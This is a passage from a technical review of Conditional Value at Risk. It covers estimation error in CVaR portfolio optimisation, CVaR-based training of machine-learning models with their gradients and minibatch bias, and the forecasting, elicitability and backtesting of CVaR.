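For 100 shares at α = 0.975, getting the error down to 10% takes 3,500 days of data, or 14 years, and getting it down to 5% takes almost 29 years. Minimising variance, which is the limiting case of the fitted normal as α approaches 1, needs about 11 observations per asset for a 5% error. Caccioli and colleagues simulated fat-tailed returns from a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom and needed 3.7 times as many observations as with normal returns for a 5% error at α = 0.975. They concluded that "nobody should be using Expected Shortfall for the purpose of portfolio optimization".

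That verdict is too broad, because the amount of data needed depends on the number of assets. The pension fund with eight exchange-traded funds and 1,255 trading days has 157 observations per asset, more than three times the 47 needed for a 5% error at α = 0.95. For 397 shares, the same accuracy would take 74 years of daily data. The calculation also assumes that investors can sell short without limit, which few can. Its method comes from the physics of disordered materials and has not been rigorously proved for this problem, but its results closely matched simulations with 50 assets.

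### Limits and penalties on the weights

The simplest remedy is to ban short selling. The weights then lie between zero and one, so a finite solution always exists. Ciliberti and colleagues point out that some of the instability remains, as large swings in the weights and many weights of exactly zero.

Papp, Kondor and Caccioli (2021), in *Optimizing Expected Shortfall under an $\ell_1$ constraint*, calculated which assets the ban removes. The ban sets the weights of volatile assets to zero more often than those of less volatile ones. Removing assets lowers the effective ratio of assets to observations, but it also reduces diversification. If returns are independent, the ban can remove at most half of the assets. With too little data, the optimiser can also return a negative risk, which makes the solution meaningless.

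A ban on short selling is an extreme case of an L1 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of absolute weights to the objective. *RM-CVaR* (2020) applies an L1 penalty to a portfolio that controls CVaR at several confidence levels. An L2 penalty adds a multiple η of the sum of squared weights. For eight assets, that sum is 1 if all the money is in one asset and 1/8 if it is spread equally, so the penalty pulls the portfolio towards equal weights. The penalty can also represent the expected cost of moving prices when the investor eventually sells. *Regularizing Portfolio Optimization* (2009) shows that CVaR minimisation with an L2 penalty is almost identical to support vector regression, a standard machine-learning method, apart from the requirement that the weights add up to a fixed total.

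Papp, Caccioli and Kondor (2016), in *Bias-variance trade-off in portfolio optimization under Expected Shortfall with $\ell_2$ regularization*, found that any L2 penalty, however small, guarantees a finite solution. A well-chosen penalty cuts the data needed for a given accuracy to about a quarter. For 100 shares at α = 0.975 and a 5% error, that means 1,800 days instead of 7,200, which is still seven years. With less data than that, the penalty determines the portfolio and the returns have little effect.

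Even the factor of four is probably generous. All assets in this calculation have the same distribution, so the true optimum is equal weights, and the penalty pulls the portfolio towards them. In a real market, equal weights are usually wrong, though perhaps less wrong than the unpenalised portfolio.

### Penalising portfolios with unreliable estimates

El Karoui and colleagues proposed a penalty aimed at the estimation error itself, and called it performance-based regularisation. It adds two limits to the CVaR programme, one on the estimated variance of the portfolio's mean return and one on the estimated variance of its CVaR. The second quantity is

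(sample variance of the excesses over ζ) / (N(1−α)²)

For the ten losses in the first section, with α = 0.80 and ζ = 2, the two excesses are 4 and 10, and the CVaR of 9 has a standard error of about 5.2. If the two worst losses were 9 and 9 instead of 6 and 12, the CVaR would be the same but the standard error would be about 4.7. A limit on the standard error between these two values would rule out the first portfolio and keep the second, because the first depends more heavily on one scenario.

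The limits are quadratic, so the problem is no longer a linear programme, and in its direct form it isn't convex. El Karoui and colleagues proved that a convex version has the same solution, so standard solvers can handle it. In their simulations, the resulting frontiers were closer to the true one on average and varied less. The user must set two limits, and tight limits keep the portfolio away from the true optimum even with unlimited data.

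Ban, El Karoui and Lim (2016), in *Machine Learning and Portfolio Optimization*, set the limits by cross-validation, which tries several values on one part of the data and tests them on another. They compared the method with plain sample optimisation, L1 and L2 penalties and equal weighting on three Fama-French data sets of returns on groups of US shares. The method beat all the alternatives on two of the three. Equal weighting is a demanding benchmark because it estimates nothing and so has no estimation error.

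### Distributionally robust portfolios

Minimising CVaR is already distributionally robust over one set of distributions, in which the listed scenarios change their probabilities but no new scenario appears. Ma, Ning and Du (2024), in *Differentiable Distributionally Robust Optimization Layers*, call such a set an ambiguity set. A different one lets the scenarios themselves move. Suppose the true returns differ from the listed ones by a distance of up to ε on average. The worst case leaves the good scenarios alone and moves each tail scenario by ε/(1−α) in the direction that hurts the portfolio most. The worst-case CVaR is then

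sample CVaR + ε‖w‖ / (1−α)

where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of squared weights if the distance is the ordinary Euclidean one. The robust portfolio is therefore a norm-penalised portfolio, with a penalty that has a meaning. With ε = 0.1 percentage points and α = 0.95, each tail scenario moves by 2 points. This adds 2 points to the CVaR of a single asset and 0.71 to that of eight equal holdings. Unlike a change in probabilities, it allows for crashes worse than any in the record.

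The result depends on how the investor measures distance. If the distance between two sets of returns is the largest difference in any one asset, ‖w‖ becomes the sum of absolute weights. That sum is 1 for every portfolio without short positions, so the robust programme gives the same weights as the ordinary one. With the Euclidean distance, a large ε leads to equal weights. The investor also has to choose ε, which is hard to do from a short history of returns.

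Ban and colleagues showed that performance-based regularisation is a form of robust optimisation with an unusual uncertainty set. Their results on the Fama-French data therefore also support robust optimisation, but only with that set.

### Fitted distributions and longer histories

An investor can also fit a distribution to past returns and draw as many scenarios as the solver can handle. More scenarios reduce the sampling error that caused the S&P 500 weight to drift in Rockafellar and Uryasev's test, but they don't reduce the error in the fitted distribution, which depends on the number of real observations. For 397 shares, 20,000 simulated scenarios (about 50 per share) are enough for an error of about 5% at α = 0.95, but that 5% doesn't include the error in the fitted distribution.

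The fitted normal needs far less data because it uses every observation to estimate the tail. However, for a given expected return, minimising CVaR under a normal or any other elliptical distribution gives the minimum-variance portfolio. El Karoui and colleagues therefore recommend solving the variance problem directly in that case, even for an investor who cares about CVaR. The differences in tail shape that would give CVaR an advantage are the hardest feature to estimate from a short record. Models that learn to generate scenarios have the same difficulty.

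In *Minimizing Shortfall*, Goldberg, Hayes and Mahmoud (2011) addressed the shortage of data by using a few factors with long histories instead of individual shares. The factors were portfolios that represent styles such as value, growth or momentum, with daily returns since 1981. They rescaled old returns to match current volatilities and correlations. They first simulated ten assets with normal returns and samples of 1,000 to 7,000 days. The optimised weights were much closer to the true ones than randomly chosen positive weights would be.

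They then compared minimum-CVaR and minimum-variance portfolios in the US, the UK and Japan from 1985 to 2010. Each portfolio held the market index plus long and short factor positions that summed to zero, and was rebalanced monthly. The minimum-CVaR portfolio earned more in all three markets and at every confidence level from 60% to 99%, although it earned less in the year or two before crises. Its advantage was largest at the low confidence levels. At 60% the tail covers 40% of days, so CVaR measures the asymmetry of returns more than extreme losses, and is estimated from far more data.

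The comparison judged the portfolios by return, although both were built only for low risk, so it does not show that minimising CVaR reduced later tail losses. The approach also assumes that the factors' tails keep their shape over decades. When Goldberg and colleagues compared separate 15-year periods, the tails of only a few of 36 factors had changed significantly, but a test on so few extreme days could easily miss a change.

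## Computing a CVaR training loss and its gradient

In the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula, a model's error on a training example can take the place of a portfolio's loss in a scenario. Let θ stand for the model's parameters and ℓᵢ(θ) for its loss on example i, such as the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. Tail training on N examples lowers

F(θ, ζ) = ζ + [1/((1−α)N)] × Σ max(ℓᵢ(θ) − ζ, 0),

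whose minimum over ζ is the CVaR of the losses. A neural network's loss is not linear in its parameters, so the linear programme no longer applies. Training takes gradient steps instead, and a minibatch may contain very few tail examples.

### The gradient uses only the tail

Suppose that (1−α)N is a whole number and that no two losses tie at the boundary of the tail. The gradient of CVaR is then the average of the gradients of the tail examples:

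∇CVaR(θ) = [1/((1−α)N)] × (sum of ∇ℓᵢ(θ) over the tail examples)

If only part of an example falls in the tail, its gradient gets the same fractional weight as its loss. Examples outside the tail only help determine which examples are in it, so small changes in their losses don't affect the step.

The formula has no term for the change in ζ as θ changes. None is needed because F is flat in ζ at its minimum, so a small shift in the threshold has no first-order effect on F. Changes in which examples make up the tail also have no first-order effect, because an example that enters the tail has the same loss at that moment as the one it replaces.

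For example, suppose a model predicts the same number θ for five targets, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, with squared error as the loss. The average loss is lowest at the mean, θ = 3.2. At α = 0.6 the tail holds the two examples with the largest losses. At θ = 3.2 these are the targets 10 and 0, with losses of 46.24 and 10.24. The slopes of these losses are −13.6 and 6.4, which average −3.6, so θ should rise. It stops rising at θ = 5, where the two slopes, −10 and 10, cancel. Moving θ from 3.2 to 5 lowers CVaR from 28.24 to 25 and raises the average loss from 12.56 to 15.8.

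### Gradient steps on the parameters and the threshold

The most direct algorithm treats ζ as one more parameter. Soma and Yoshida (2020), in *Statistical Learning with Conditional Value at Risk*, analysed this method. With a step size η, each step goes as follows:

1. Draw an example and compute its loss ℓ.
2. If ℓ is above ζ, move θ against the gradient of ℓ with a step of η/(1−α), and raise ζ by ηα/(1−α).
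3. If ℓ is below ζ, leave θ alone and lower ζ by η.

At α = 0.95, ζ rises by 19η when an example's loss exceeds it and falls by η when the loss is below it, so it settles where 5% of the losses exceed it. With a minibatch, the algorithm averages these moves over the batch. For any fixed ζ, F is an average over examples, so the minibatch gradient equals the full gradient on average.

For convex losses between 0 and 1 with bounded gradients, Soma and Yoshida proved that the expected gap to the lowest possible CVaR shrinks as 1/√n after n examples, with a constant that grows roughly as 1/(1−α). They smoothed the kink in max(x, 0) so that the algorithm could pass over the data several times. For non-convex losses, they proved only that F at the final θ and ζ is close to the true CVaR at that θ, which doesn't show that θ is a good choice. The slowest term in that guarantee shrinks as n^(−1/6),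 so making it ten times smaller takes a million times as many examples.

The drawback is that the gradient estimates are noisy. At α = 0.95, a minibatch of 32 contains 1.6 tail examples on average, and 19% of batches contain none and leave θ unchanged. When a tail example appears, the algorithm multiplies its gradient by 20. Curi, Jegelka and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning*, blame this combination for the method's poor results on deep networks. *An adaptive importance sampling algorithm for risk-averse optimization* (2025) likewise finds that the variance of the gradient typically grows with the confidence level, so optimising the tail takes considerably more computation than optimising an average.

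Curi and colleagues' algorithm, Ada-CVaR, changes how training examples are drawn. It starts by giving every example the same weight. At each step it draws an example with a probability that depends on its weight but never exceeds 1/((1−α)N), takes an unscaled gradient step on it, and then raises its weight by more the larger its loss was. Training therefore starts close to average-loss training and gradually moves towards the tail. The algorithm requires storing and updating a weight for each example.

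### Sorting each minibatch

A simpler algorithm needs no threshold variable:

1. Draw a minibatch of n examples and compute their losses.
2. Keep the (1−α)n largest losses, splitting the last one if necessary.
3. Average the gradients of those examples with the same weights, and take a step.

If the batch has fewer than 1/(1−α) examples, the algorithm uses only the single worst one. Every batch now contributes a gradient, but the batch's CVaR is too low on average, because each batch picks its own best threshold. Take the ten losses from the first section (−7, −5, −4, −3, −2, −1, 0, 2, 6, 12) as the whole training set, with α = 0.80 and a true CVaR of 9. In a batch of five drawn with replacement, the tail is the worst of the five. The worst draw is at most the k-th smallest loss with probability (k/10)⁵, which gives an expected worst loss of 6.69. Larger batches have a smaller bias:

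| Batch size | Examples in the batch's tail | Expected batch CVaR | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 6.69 | −2.31 |
| 10 | 2 | 7.57 | −1.43 |
| 20 | 4 | 8.13 | −0.87 |
| 50 | 10 | 8.53 | −0.47 |
| 100 | 20 | 8.68 | −0.32 |
| 500 | 100 | 8.86 | −0.14 |

The bias systematically changes the objective, so averaging over many batches does not remove it. With batches of five, the loss of 12 is the worst in 41% of batches, 6 in 26%, 2 in 16%, 0 in 9%, and one of the six gains in the remaining 8%. On average, the algorithm follows the gradient of the losses averaged with these weights. CVaR instead puts 50% on each of the two worst losses, so training on small batches in effect minimises a milder measure of risk.

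Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proved that the bias is at most a constant times

B × min(1, 1/√((1−α)n))

where B is the range of possible losses. Nothing better holds in general, since losses that are either 0 or B reach this rate. If the quantiles of the loss change smoothly near α, the bias shrinks as 1/n. For losses spread evenly between 0 and 1, for instance, it is exactly α/(2(n+1)) when the tail holds a whole number of examples. The ten losses are a slow case because their quantile jumps from 2 to 6 exactly at α = 0.80, and going from 50 examples to 500 cuts the bias only to about a third.

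### Convergence and cost

Levy and colleagues also counted how many example gradients each method needs to come within ε of the lowest CVaR, for convex losses. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Its last column gives each count relative to that of average-loss training, for α = 0.95 and 60,000 examples.

| Method | Gradients needed | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss, minibatches | 1/ε² | 1 |
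| CVaR, whole training set at every step | N/ε² | 60,000 |
| CVaR, steps on θ and ζ | 1/((1−α)²ε²) | 400 |
| CVaR, multilevel estimator | 1/((1−α)ε²) | 20 |

No method that learns from randomly drawn examples can beat the last row by more than logarithmic factors. The sorted minibatch matches it under extra conditions on the loss. Ada-CVaR's worst-case guarantee is no better than that of using the whole training set, although Levy and colleagues acknowledge that it outperforms steps on θ and ζ in practice.

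The multilevel estimator has the small bias of a large batch but uses fewer examples per step on average. It computes the tail gradient of a small batch and adds a correction from a batch of random size, usually small but occasionally very large. To get the correction, it subtracts the average of the tail gradients of that batch's two halves from the tail gradient of the whole batch. That difference is divided by the probability of drawing that size. With a smallest batch of 10 and a largest of 10,240, the estimator uses 110 examples per step on average and has the same expected gradient as the largest batch.

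In experiments by Levy and colleagues, the simpler mini-batch method worked better than the multilevel estimator, which was too noisy. They trained linear classifiers on features from pretrained networks to recognise digits, using 60,000 handwritten images and 600 typed ones, and to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. To come within 2% of the best objective value, using the whole training set took 27 to 36 times as much computation as batches of 50 to 5,000 on ImageNet, and 9 to 16 times as much on the digits.

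Levy and colleagues report that the error from small batches becomes negligible at sizes as small as 10, far below what the worst-case bound suggests. They attribute this to the batch objective and the true one having similar minimisers even when their values differ. But in the timings on the digits data, batches of 10 never came within 2% of the optimum for a related objective, which penalises uneven weights instead of capping them.

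Soma and Yoshida compared both minibatch algorithms with ordinary training on regression and classification tasks, using batches of 512. Taking steps on θ and ζ gave a much lower CVaR than ordinary training and a slightly lower CVaR than sorting each batch. They tuned every method for the lowest average loss, so the tuning did not favour either tail method.

### Soft weights

Sorting gives each example a weight of 0 or 1, except that an example at the boundary may get a fractional weight, and a tiny change in a loss can move an example's weight from 0 to 1 or back. In *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning*, Mandi, Berden and colleagues (2026) derived smooth weights from the dual form of CVaR, in which the worst-case weights maximise the weighted loss. Their training method, RESTRO, is for forecasters that feed an optimiser, but the same weights work for any loss.

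Let K = (1−α)N and multiply each dual weight qᵢ by K to get λᵢ. CVaR is then the maximum of (Σλᵢℓᵢ)/K over all λᵢ between 0 and 1 that add up to K. Mandi and colleagues add an entropy term, which is largest when the weights are away from 0 and 1:

maximise Σ λᵢℓᵢ − (1/s) Σ [λᵢ log λᵢ + (1−λᵢ) log(1−λᵢ)]

The sharpness s controls how much the entropy matters. With ζ as the multiplier for the condition Σλᵢ = K, setting the derivative for λᵢ to zero gives

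ℓᵢ − (1/s) log(λᵢ/(1−λᵢ)) − ζ = 0, so λᵢ = σ(s(ℓᵢ − ζ)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1+e^(−x)) is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The threshold ζ is the number at which the weights add up to K. For the ten losses at α = 0.80, the weights must add up to 2:

| Sharpness s | ζ | Weight on 12 | on 6 | on 2 | on 0 | on the six gains together | Weighted average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
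| No smoothing | 2 to 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 4.12 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 8.70 |
| 0.25 | 7.05 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 5.57 |

A low sharpness s moves the objective towards the plain average and uses more of the data. The smoothed objective, including its entropy term, is never below CVaR, and at α = 0.80 it exceeds CVaR by at most 2.5/s. Replacing max(x, 0) in F with (1/s) log(1 + e^(sx)), one of the smoothings Soma and Yoshida considered, and minimising over ζ gives the same function. The two methods therefore differ only in whether the algorithm learns ζ gradually or solves for it at each step.

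Each training step computes the losses in a minibatch, sets ζ, computes the weights and updates the model using the weighted sum of the gradients. In practice, RESTRO sets ζ to the α-quantile of the batch losses, which is close to the exact solution for large s. This shortcut brings back the minibatch bias. Mandi and colleagues prove their accuracy guarantee for the exact threshold on the whole training set, so the guarantee does not cover the shortcut.

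The code must treat the weights as constants when it computes the gradient because, as with the threshold in the plain CVaR gradient, a change in the weights has no first-order effect at the maximum. If the software differentiates through the sigmoid with ζ fixed, the gradient of the loss of 6 gets a weight of 1.56 instead of 0.87 at s = 1, and the loss of −2 gets a negative weight, so training would make that outcome worse. RESTRO divides each loss by ζ to make s independent of the scale of the losses. This is safe for regret, the amount by which a decision falls short of the best one in hindsight, because regret is never negative. A portfolio's VaR can be negative when it represents a gain, and dividing by a negative ζ reverses the order of the weights, so the best outcomes get the most weight.

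### Rare and extreme losses

The guarantees of Soma and Yoshida and of Levy and colleagues require the loss to be bounded. Holland and Haress (2020), in *Learning with CVaR-based feedback under potentially heavy tails*, assume only that the loss has a finite variance and that its distribution is well behaved near VaR. Under these weaker assumptions, one extreme loss can make an ordinary estimate of CVaR very inaccurate.

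One robust estimator of CVaR uses half of the data to estimate VaR. In the other half, it replaces every loss below VaR with zero, takes a robust average and divides by 1−α. The median of means is one such average. It splits the values into groups and takes the median of the group averages, so a single extreme loss can distort only one of them.

The robust estimate is easy to compute but hard to minimise, because it may not be convex in θ. Holland and Haress therefore use it only to choose among trained models. They split the training data into parts, update θ and ζ on each part separately, and keep the model with the lowest robust CVaR on fresh data. For convex losses, seven parallel runs are enough for a guarantee that holds with 97% probability.

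At α = 0.999, a batch of 2,000 outcomes has only two tail examples. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, instead fit a distribution to all losses above a lower threshold u and extrapolate from it. Extreme value theory shows that, for a wide class of distributions, the excesses over a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. This has a scale b and a shape ξ, and a larger ξ means a fatter tail. If the excesses have mean m and variance v, the estimates are

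ξ = (v − m²)/(2v) and b = m(v + m²)/(2v),

and with r = P(L > u)/(1−α),

CVaR ≈ u + [b/(1−ξ)] × [1 + (r^ξ − 1)/ξ].

Suppose 100 of the 2,000 losses exceed u, and their excesses over u have mean 1 and variance 2. Then ξ = 0.25, b = 0.75 and r = 50, and CVaR is about u + 7.64. All 100 losses contribute to the gradient because they all affect the mean and variance. The formula for ξ cannot exceed 0.5, so the method understates the fattest tails. The algorithm chooses u at each step with a statistical test, and uses ordinary CVaR if no threshold passes.

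Pérez Mendoza and Godin tested this on a network that hedges an option, at α = 0.999. Training was faster and steadier with the new method than with the ordinary one for the first 15 of 50 passes over the data, but after about 20 passes the two gave about the same CVaR on validation data. On 100,000 new price paths, the mean hedging error was −1.31 for both networks. On 3,000 paths selected because the option's payoff was in its top 0.1%, the new method cut the mean error from 17.49 to 10.03. The new method therefore did better in one kind of extreme market, but this doesn't show that it lowers CVaR overall.

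### Pooled and per-context tails

A training set usually covers many contexts, such as different months or customers, and the tail can be defined in two ways. The pooled tail contains the worst outcomes over all contexts and has one threshold. Per-context tails contain the worst outcomes within each context, each with its own threshold, and the loss is the average of their CVaRs.

Suppose α = 0.5 and there are two equally likely time windows, one with losses of 0 and 1 and the other with losses of 4 and 10. Per-context CVaR averages the worst half of each window, 1 and 10, which gives 5.5. Pooled CVaR averages the worst half of all four losses, 4 and 10, which gives 7. Pooled training therefore uses only the second window, while per-context training uses the worst loss in each.

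Mandi and colleagues proved that the pooled figure is never smaller. Take any number ζ as a shared threshold. In each context x, CVaR is the minimum over all thresholds, so

CVaR(L | x) ≤ ζ + E[max(L − ζ, 0) | x] / (1−α).

Averaging both sides over the contexts gives

average of CVaR(L | x) ≤ ζ + E[max(L − ζ, 0)] / (1−α).

This holds for every ζ, including the one that minimises the right-hand side, and that minimum is the pooled CVaR. The two figures are equal when one threshold is optimal in every context. If the second window had losses of 0.5 and 10, any ζ from 0.5 to 1 would be optimal for both windows, and both figures would be 5.5.

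The minibatch bias is a case of the same inequality, with each random batch as a context. Training on the largest losses in each batch minimises the tail loss within each time window if every batch comes from a single window, but approximately minimises the pooled tail loss if each batch mixes examples from all windows.

The choice of tail depends on the decision. Mandi and colleagues argue that the pooled tail suits someone who faces a stream of cases and cares about the worst of them. The per-context tail suits someone who must limit risk on every date, such as a trader with a daily limit. The pooled tail can also concentrate training on turbulent periods in which large errors are unavoidable.

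A typical forecasting data set has one outcome per context, which is too few to estimate a tail, so computing the per-context CVaR requires a model of the possible outcomes in each context. A month of daily returns allows a direct estimate, but 21 days include only about one tail day at α = 0.95.

### Effects on ordinary predictors

Tail training can improve results on groups of examples that average-loss training fits poorly. In the digits experiment, where typed digits are 1% of the data, Levy and colleagues reduced the loss on the worst subgroup by 17.5% to 27% with almost no increase in average loss, though accuracy on that subgroup improved only slightly. On ImageNet, accuracy on the ten worst classes rose by about four percentage points, while average accuracy fell by about one point and average loss rose by up to 10%. These ranges cover CVaR and two related objectives.

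If the groups are known, targeting them directly can work better. Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher (2023), in *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class*, trained image classifiers on pictures altered to fool them. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, ordinary training of this kind gave 51.4% average accuracy on altered test images and 23.5% for the worst class. Drawing more examples from the hardest classes raised worst-class accuracy to 32.0% and lowered the average to 50.1%. Minimising CVaR over classes raised worst-class accuracy to only 24.4%.

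For some classifiers tail training cannot help at all. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, considered models judged by 0-1 error, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If a model is wrong on a share e of the examples, the worst 1−α share contains as many errors as will fit, so

CVaR = min(1, e/(1−α)).

With 3% errors and α = 0.95, CVaR is 0.6. Since CVaR never falls when e rises, the classifier with the fewest errors also has the lowest CVaR. Training usually uses a smooth loss instead of 0-1 error, and minimising the CVaR of a smooth loss can give a different model from minimising its average. Consistent with this, Levy and colleagues found benefits mainly in continuous measures of performance. Soma and Yoshida did get higher accuracy from tail training on some tasks, which is possible because minimising the average of a smooth loss need not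 minimise the number of errors. A network flexible enough to fit every training example perfectly can bring both the average loss and the CVaR to zero, so the two objectives then agree.

The theorem assumes that a model always gives the same answer to the same input. Zhai and colleagues drop this assumption by training several models and picking one at random for each prediction. Suppose five models are each right 90% of the time, and at least four of them are right on every example. At α = 0.90, each model alone has a CVaR of 1, but picking among them with equal probability gives a CVaR of 0.2. The average error is still 10%, but it is spread over more examples. The best mixing probabilities come from the same linear programme as portfolio weights, with models in place of assets and examples in place of scenarios. On four benchmark data sets, the mixtures had better tail performance than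 single models.

Wrong labels can distort tail training, because a good model has a large loss on a mislabelled example. At α = 0.95, if 2% of the labels are wrong and the model fits the rest well, the errors can make up 40% of the tail. In the five-target example above, suppose the target of 10 was a typing error for 1. With the correct value, average-loss training would predict 1.4 and tail training 1.5. The error raises the average-loss prediction to 3.2 and the tail prediction to 5, so the tail prediction moves almost twice as far. The largest losses need checking before tail training starts, because CVaR treats a mistake in the data the same way as a rare case that the model should learn.

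## Training a model to forecast the tail

Tail training changes which errors count most in fitting a model. A risk manager may instead want a model that only forecasts tomorrow's VaR and CVaR from today's data. Minimising the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula already trains a VaR forecaster, but forecasting CVaR takes an extra step.

### Quantile regression inside the formula

Quantile regression finds the α-quantile by minimising the pinball loss. This charges α for each unit by which the outcome exceeds the forecast and 1−α for each unit by which it falls short:

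pinball(L, ζ) = α max(L − ζ, 0) + (1−α) max(ζ − L, 0)

At α = 0.95, a forecast that is too low costs 19 times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. To connect this with F, write the loss as

L = ζ + max(L − ζ, 0) − max(ζ − L, 0).

Adding pinball(L, ζ)/(1−α) cancels the last term and leaves ζ + [1 + α/(1−α)] max(L − ζ, 0). The square bracket equals 1/(1−α), so averaging over outcomes gives

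F(ζ) = E[L] + E[pinball(L, ζ)] / (1−α).

For the ten losses in the first section, with α = 0.80 and ζ = 2, the average loss is −0.2 and the average pinball loss is 1.84, so F = −0.2 + 1.84/0.2 = 9, as before. The average loss does not depend on ζ, so minimising F over ζ is the same as quantile regression.

A model ζ(x) can replace the single number ζ, where x is today's data, such as recent returns. If the model is flexible enough, minimising the average of F over all days makes ζ(x) the VaR for each x. The minimum is the average per-context CVaR, which is 5.5 for the two time windows in the previous section, whereas a single threshold gives the pooled CVaR of 7.

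Training needs only one outcome per day, because what the model learns from one day also changes its forecasts for days with similar data.

This procedure gives a VaR forecast. For the CVaR forecast, define the reserve cost of a single outcome as

c = ζ + max(L − ζ, 0) / (1−α).

The average of c is F(ζ), which equals CVaR when ζ is VaR. A second model that predicts c from x with squared error therefore forecasts CVaR. Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2013) described this two-step approach in *What is the best risk measure in practice?* and warned that choosing the best method for each step separately may not give the best forecast overall.

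### Why CVaR has no scoring function of its own

A scoring function compares one forecast with one outcome, and lower scores are better. It is strictly consistent for a quantity if forecasting the quantity's true value gives a lower expected score than any other forecast. Squared error is strictly consistent for the mean, and so is the pinball loss for a quantile. A quantity is called elicitable if it has a strictly consistent scoring function. Gneiting proved in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009, printed in 2011) that CVaR is not elicitable.

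The proof uses a condition that Osband found in 1985. Suppose two distributions have the same true value t, so that forecasting t gives the lowest expected score under both. The expected score under a mixture of them is a weighted average of their expected scores, so forecasting t also gives the lowest expected score under any mixture. The mixture must therefore have the true value t.

CVaR breaks this condition. At α = 0.80, a certain loss of 5 has a CVaR of 5. A loss of 10 with probability 10%, and otherwise nothing, also has a CVaR of 5, because half of its tail is a loss of 10 and half is zero. If a coin toss decides which of the two applies, the loss is 10 with probability 5%, 5 with probability 50% and 0 otherwise. The worst 20% of outcomes then average

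(0.05 × 10 + 0.15 × 5) / 0.20 = 6.25.

Any score that favoured a forecast of 5 in both original cases would also favour 5 here, which is wrong.

The two distributions in the example have different VaRs, 5 and 0. Among distributions with the same VaR, CVaR is elicitable, because it is the mean of the reserve cost c at a fixed ζ, and means are elicitable. This suggests scoring forecasts of VaR and CVaR together.

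### A joint score for VaR and CVaR

Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that VaR and CVaR are jointly elicitable for distributions with a finite mean and a unique α-quantile. Under some further conditions, they also found the general form of every strictly consistent score for the pair. It contains two functions that the user may choose. Zhang and Godin (2026), in *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures*, write the score for losses and set one of the two to zero. With a logarithm for the other, the score for a VaR forecast ζ and a positive CVaR forecast e is, apart from a term that does not depend on the forecasts,

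S = log e + c/e − 1.

For any e, the average score is lowest at ζ = VaR, which minimises the average of c. That minimum is CVaR, so the average score becomes log e + CVaR/e, which is lowest at e = CVaR. The term c/e penalises a CVaR forecast that is too low, and log e penalises one that is too high. Without log e, the model could keep lowering its score by raising e.

The table gives average scores over the ten losses at α = 0.80, where CVaR is 9.

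| VaR forecast ζ | CVaR forecast e | Average c | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 2.197 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 2.292 |
| 2 | 12 | 9 | 2.235 |
| 0 | 9 | 10 | 2.308 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 2.303 |

A CVaR forecast that is 3 too low adds 0.095 to the score, and one 3 too high adds 0.038. In the last row, the VaR forecast is too low and the best matching CVaR forecast is too high, so an error in VaR leads to an error in CVaR. Any ζ from 2 to 6 gives the same lowest score, as it did for F.

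Most of the information about CVaR comes from a few days. With the correct forecasts, the eight outcomes with a loss of 2 or less all have c = 2 and a score of 1.42, whether the portfolio gained 7 or lost 2. The loss of 12 has c = 52 and a score of 6.97.

Fissler and Ziegel left open which functions to choose. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, every valid choice leads to the same forecasts, but in practice the choice affects training. An earlier score by Acerbi and Székely works only if CVaR is less than a constant W times VaR, so the user must set W in advance. A W that suits normal returns may be too small for fat-tailed ones. Zhang and Godin tried several functions in a hedging problem. Logarithmic and fractional-power scores gave the most accurate risk estimates when there were enough tail outcomes, while functions whose gradients level off were more stable at extreme levels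 with very few tail outcomes.

Zhang and Godin use one network to forecast VaR and another to forecast the non-negative gap between VaR and CVaR, so the CVaR forecast can never be below the VaR forecast. They also shift the risk estimates during training to a range where the score is more curved, which is harmless because CVaR is translation invariant. Without the shift, training was unstable or diverged.

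An alternative to training on this score is a volatility model such as GARCH, which forecasts tomorrow's variance from past squared returns. It usually multiplies its volatility forecast by one fixed number to get VaR and by another to get CVaR. Fitting it uses the size of every return, whereas the joint score ignores how far a loss falls below the VaR forecast. Training on the joint score lets the ratio of CVaR to VaR change from day to day, but this helps only if the shape of the tail changes and the data include enough extreme days to show it.

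### The dispute over backtesting

Gneiting concluded that "it remains unclear how one might assess and compare CVaR forecasts", and thought this might partly explain why so few studies had tried to do so. According to *Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014), opponents of CVaR used the result to argue for keeping VaR.

Acerbi and Szekely (2014), in *Backtesting Expected Shortfall*, replied that elicitability matters for choosing between models but hardly at all for testing one. A test checks whether a bank's forecasts are compatible with its losses, which does not require a score that ranks competing forecasts. They proposed three tests that assume no particular distribution of returns, found them more powerful than the Basel test of VaR, and noted that one of them needs no more stored data than an ordinary VaR backtest.

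CVaR forecasts can be tested using the ratio of each day's loss to the forecast CVaR, counted as zero when the loss does not exceed the forecast VaR. If the loss has a continuous distribution and both forecasts are correct, this ratio averages 1−α, so over 250 days at α = 0.975 the ratios should add up to about 6.25. If nine losses exceed VaR and average 1.2 times the forecast CVaR, the total is 10.8. For independent normal losses with mean zero, the total has a standard deviation of 2.5, so this result is 1.8 standard deviations too high and suggests that the bank underestimates its risk.

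This identity needs a VaR forecast as well as a CVaR forecast. Acerbi and Szekely (2017), in *General properties of backtestable statistics*, later gave a stricter definition, under which a backtest may use only the forecast being tested and the outcomes. Only elicitable statistics can meet this definition, so CVaR, which is not elicitable, cannot be backtested on its own. Bayer and Dimitriadis (2018), in *Regression Based Expected Shortfall Backtesting*, still need only CVaR forecasts from the bank, because their test estimates the quantile itself by regressing the VaR and CVaR of the returns on those forecasts. If the forecasts are right, the CVaR regression has an intercept of zero and a slope of one.

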